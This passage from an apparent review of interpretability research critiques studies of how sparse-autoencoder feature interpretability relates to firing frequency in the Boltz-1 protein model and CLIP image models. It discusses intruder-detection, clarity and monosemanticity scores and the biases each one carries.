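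The training procedure may also keep the rarest features from settling on one pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues count a feature as dead during training if it hasn't fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens (about 164,000 tokens). An extra training term then pushes dead features to reconstruct what the others missed. If firings are independent, a feature that fires on 1 token in a million has an 85% chance of not firing for that long. It would count as dead most of the time, and the extra term would keep pulling it towards other patterns. If it then failed to reappear in another run, that would reflect how the dictionary was trained and would be weak evidence about whether the language model uses the concept.

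## Does the pattern hold in vision and protein models?

The pattern holds only in part. The decline that Smith and colleagues measured in a language model roughly matches a finding in a protein model, where features that fire often almost never had a clear meaning. In an image model, the trend was reversed. Both results are weak evidence about frequency, because the protein finding has no published figures and the image finding relies on a score that probably penalises rare features.

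### Features of a protein-structure model

Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Its features fire on residues, the individual amino acids in the chain, rather than on words. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a dictionary of 2,048 features trained on one layer of the model. Their paper, *Efficient Auto-Interpretability of AI Models in Biology*, is a revision of the Boltz-1 paper cited in earlier sections.

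Jedryszek and Crook used intruder detection, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and marked stretches of 33 residues in place of text snippets. The intruder came from around the peak of a different feature, and guessing again gives an accuracy of 0.2. They called a feature interpretable if the judge found the intruder in at least half of its 24 to 54 trials. A judge that guessed would reach that threshold for at most about 1 feature in 1,000.

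Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 features, 50 from each of three frequency bins, and 141 remained after a screen removed features that fire almost everywhere or in too few proteins. All three bins lie between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, so the sample contains no high-frequency features. Seventeen of the 141 features (12%) reached the threshold, and accuracy over all 5,640 trials was 0.343. Jedryszek and Crook do not report accuracy by bin, so their results do not show whether accuracy varies with firing frequency even within this range.

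Their remark about frequent features comes from their earlier frequency-matched comparison of stable and unstable features, which found no difference. They attribute this to the matching, which put both groups in a high-frequency band "where almost no latent is crisply interpretable". If nearly every feature in both groups fails to reach the bar, the comparison can't show whether stability predicts interpretability. In the lower band, 9 of 17 stable features reached the bar, compared with 8 of 124 unstable ones.

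"Almost no" is hard to interpret without numbers, because most features in the lower band failed too. If the earlier comparison had covered 20 features, a 12% pass rate would have produced two or three interpretable ones on average, and none 8% of the time.

A short limit on the judge's answers could also have contributed. On 20 features known to detect single amino acids, the judge scored 0.17 when Jedryszek and Crook limited its answers to 16 tokens and 0.97 when they allowed 512. They had looked for a fault in the test because every feature scored near chance in an early pilot. They do not say which limit they used in the frequency-matched comparison.

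Jedryszek and Crook ran a larger check without a language model, measuring how well each of 12,204 features from 21 layers matched any of 15 annotated properties, such as being part of a helix or a binding site. Between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency within a layer, stable features were 1.7 times as likely as the average feature to match a property. The ratio was about 1.45 between the 60th and 80th percentiles and about 1 in the top fifth. These ratios show the frequencies at which stability predicts a match, but they show little about how many frequent features are interpretable, since the ratio would be 1 if all of them were or if hardly any were.

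### What the protein test rewards

The judge mostly identified intruders by amino acid type. Of the 25 features that fire mainly on a single amino acid, 14 met the threshold, compared with 1 of the 111 that fire on a mixture of amino acids. In the 150 trials where the intruder's marked residues were the same type as those in the genuine examples, the judge's accuracy fell to 0.153, no better than guessing.

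A test like this should favour rarer features. The paper's enrichment figures imply that tryptophan makes up about 1% of residues, glycine about 7%, and leucine and isoleucine together about 14%. The dictionary has 256 features active on each residue, so its average feature fires on 12.5% of residues. A feature that common cannot respond to one amino acid alone. It could still pass if its strongest activations fell on one amino acid, because the test marks only residues near the feature's peak activation.

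Features that fire often are also poor targets for the intruder test. The feature under test fired somewhere in the intruder in 5.8% of trials, mostly when it was one of the densest in the sample, and this did not measurably change accuracy. But a feature that fires independently on 1 residue in 8 would fire in 99% of 33-residue stretches. Nearly every intruder would then contain real firings, and only the marks, which the researchers copied from another example, could distinguish it from the real examples.

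Some very rare features passed easily. One fires strongly on 17 of about 200,000 residues. All 17 are histidines, and nine of them sit in a three-residue motif from the catalytic part of certain enzymes, which is 114 times the rate for histidines in general. The judge found the intruder in 71% of this feature's trials.

A scoring method can hide an over-broad description of these features. Ten of the 17 interpretable features, like the histidine feature, fire on only a small fraction of the residues of their preferred amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook simulated a scorer that predicts a firing on every residue of that amino acid and nowhere else. On random stretches of protein, its median correlation with these ten features was 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the other seven, which follow their amino acid more closely. When half the stretches were the feature's strongest examples, the median for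 the ten rose to 0.47, so only the random sample makes it obvious that "histidine" is a bad description of the motif feature.

### Clarity in an image model

CLIP is a family of models that learn to match images with captions. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 30,000 features on the single vector CLIP uses to summarise an image. A feature's firing frequency is therefore the share of images it fires on, which is closer to context frequency in a language model than to token frequency. With 64 features active per image, the average feature fires on 1 image in 469.

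Each feature's score is its clarity, which is high when the 20 images that activate the feature most strongly are similar to one another. A second model, Mobile-CLIP-S2, turns each image into a vector to measure this similarity. The score uses no description of the feature and no non-activating images, so a feature can have high clarity even if it also fires weakly on thousands of unrelated images.

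For one CLIP model, Dreyer and colleagues kept the 17,455 features that fired at least 20 times and found that most had low clarity. Clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with activation strength on the same 20 images. It also correlated positively with firing frequency, but more weakly, and this correlation was more visible on a logarithmic scale. The pattern appeared in CLIP models of four sizes. Dreyer and colleagues write that this contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability.

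The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The usual claim is that a dictionary with fewer active features per input has clearer features. Dreyer and colleagues kept that number at 64 and compared features within a dictionary, so they didn't test that claim.

Firing strength may also account for some of the correlation between frequency and clarity. If features that fire more often also fire more strongly, frequency will correlate with clarity even if it doesn't affect it. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between frequency and strength would alone produce a correlation of about 0.38 between frequency and clarity. The paper does not compare features of equal strength.

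### Twenty images of a rare feature

The fixed number of images is a bigger problem. Dreyer and colleagues measured firing frequency on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their appendix mentions both the test set and the training set of about 1.28 million images as the source of the images used to measure clarity. The table shows how much of a feature's activity the top 20 images cover in each set.

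| Share of images on which the feature fires | Firings in 50,000 images | Covered by the top 20 | Firings in 1.28 million images | Covered by the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 128,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 4% | 12,800 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 469 (average) | 107 | 19% | 2,730 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 20 | 100% | 512 | 4% |
| 1 in 64,000 | 0.8 | – | 20 | 100% |

The top 20 images show only a common feature's very strongest activations, as with explainers that read only the strongest examples. For a feature near the minimum of 20 firings, the top 20 images also include its weakest activations.

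Suppose two features are equally clean, so that the strongest quarter of each one's firings show its concept and the rest are unrelated images. Let two images of the concept have a similarity of 0.8 and any other pair 0.2. A feature with 1,000 firings has 250 images of its concept, so its top 20 all show the concept and their average similarity is 0.8. A feature with 40 firings has only ten, so only 45 of the 190 pairs among its top 20 images are pairs of concept images, and the average similarity drops to 0.34. Clarity would therefore rise with frequency even though the features are equally clean.

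In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) avoided using a fixed number of images for the related reason that features differ in how specialised they are. Their monosemanticity score compares all images in a large collection and weights each one by how strongly it activates the feature, so weak activations count for little.

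Any score of this kind also depends on the model that judges resemblance. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that two arbitrary images had an average similarity of 0.52 under CLIP but 0.07 under DINOv3, a model trained on images alone. CLIP consistently gave the highest monosemanticity scores, and some high-scoring features of CLIP had visibly mixed images. They did not test Mobile-CLIP-S2, but if it behaves like CLIP, it also rates unrelated images as fairly similar, which makes differences in clarity between features harder to see.

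### Two measures that rank the same dictionaries differently

A comparison of whole dictionaries suggests that the choice of measure can reverse a trend. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to images. They cut each picture into 16 squares and had a model caption each square. A language model then used the captions to describe a feature and predicted the feature's value on every square of other pictures.

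The table shows the average result for each of three dictionary designs across nine combinations of three image models and three image datasets. Frequency is the average feature's firing rate, measured over image patches.

| Design | Average firing frequency | Mean simulation score | Mean monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
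| Matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Matching pursuit, the sparsest design, has the best average simulation score and the worst monosemanticity score. It had the highest simulation score in six of the nine combinations of image model and image dataset, but monosemanticity fell as firing frequency fell in all nine. Across all 27 dictionaries, Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, between the two scores or between either score and the other quality measures they tried.

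These are averages over dictionaries that differ in more than sparsity, and TopK's low simulation score shows that frequency alone does not determine the ranking. The monosemanticity scores are also far below the 0.1 to 0.6 that Pach and colleagues reported for dictionaries trained on whole images, so they may partly reflect how the score scales with activation values. The simulation scores had a correlation of 0.62 with scores from people's own predictions, but that comparison covered only 14 pictures and two features.

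### Why the protein and image results might disagree

The Boltz-1 and CLIP studies differ in at least four ways that could change the sign of a trend, and neither study isolates any of them.

| Difference | Boltz-1 | CLIP | Did either study vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency range | Average feature fires on 1 residue in 8 | Average feature fires on 1 image in 469 | Jedryszek and Crook tried two bands, but give no figures for the upper one |
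| Measure | Intruder detection | Similarity of the top 20 images | No |
| Amount of data | About 200,000 residues | 50,000 to 1.28 million images | Not for the frequency trend |
| Kind of data | Protein chains | Photographs | No |

The studies' different scoring measures seem the most likely cause of their opposite results. Intruder detection on proteins gives higher scores to features tied to one amino acid, which cannot fire very often, while clarity gives lower scores to features that fire rarely. Each bias is in the same direction as the trend its study reported.

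The two results could also be consistent if the dictionaries cover different frequency ranges. Interpretability might rise with frequency among rare features, some of which have barely been trained, and fall among dense ones. The CLIP dictionary would then mostly contain features from the rising range, and the Boltz-1 dictionary features from the falling range. This comparison is loose because frequency is a share of images in CLIP and a share of residues in Boltz-1.

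Two simple reanalyses would help. Jedryszek and Crook could split their 5,640 existing trials by frequency bin without calling the judge again, although this would still leave out the high-frequency band. Dreyer and colleagues could recompute clarity on 20 images from the strongest tenth of each feature's firings, using only features with at least 200 firings. If clarity still rose with frequency, the original use of a fixed top 20 images could not be the reason.
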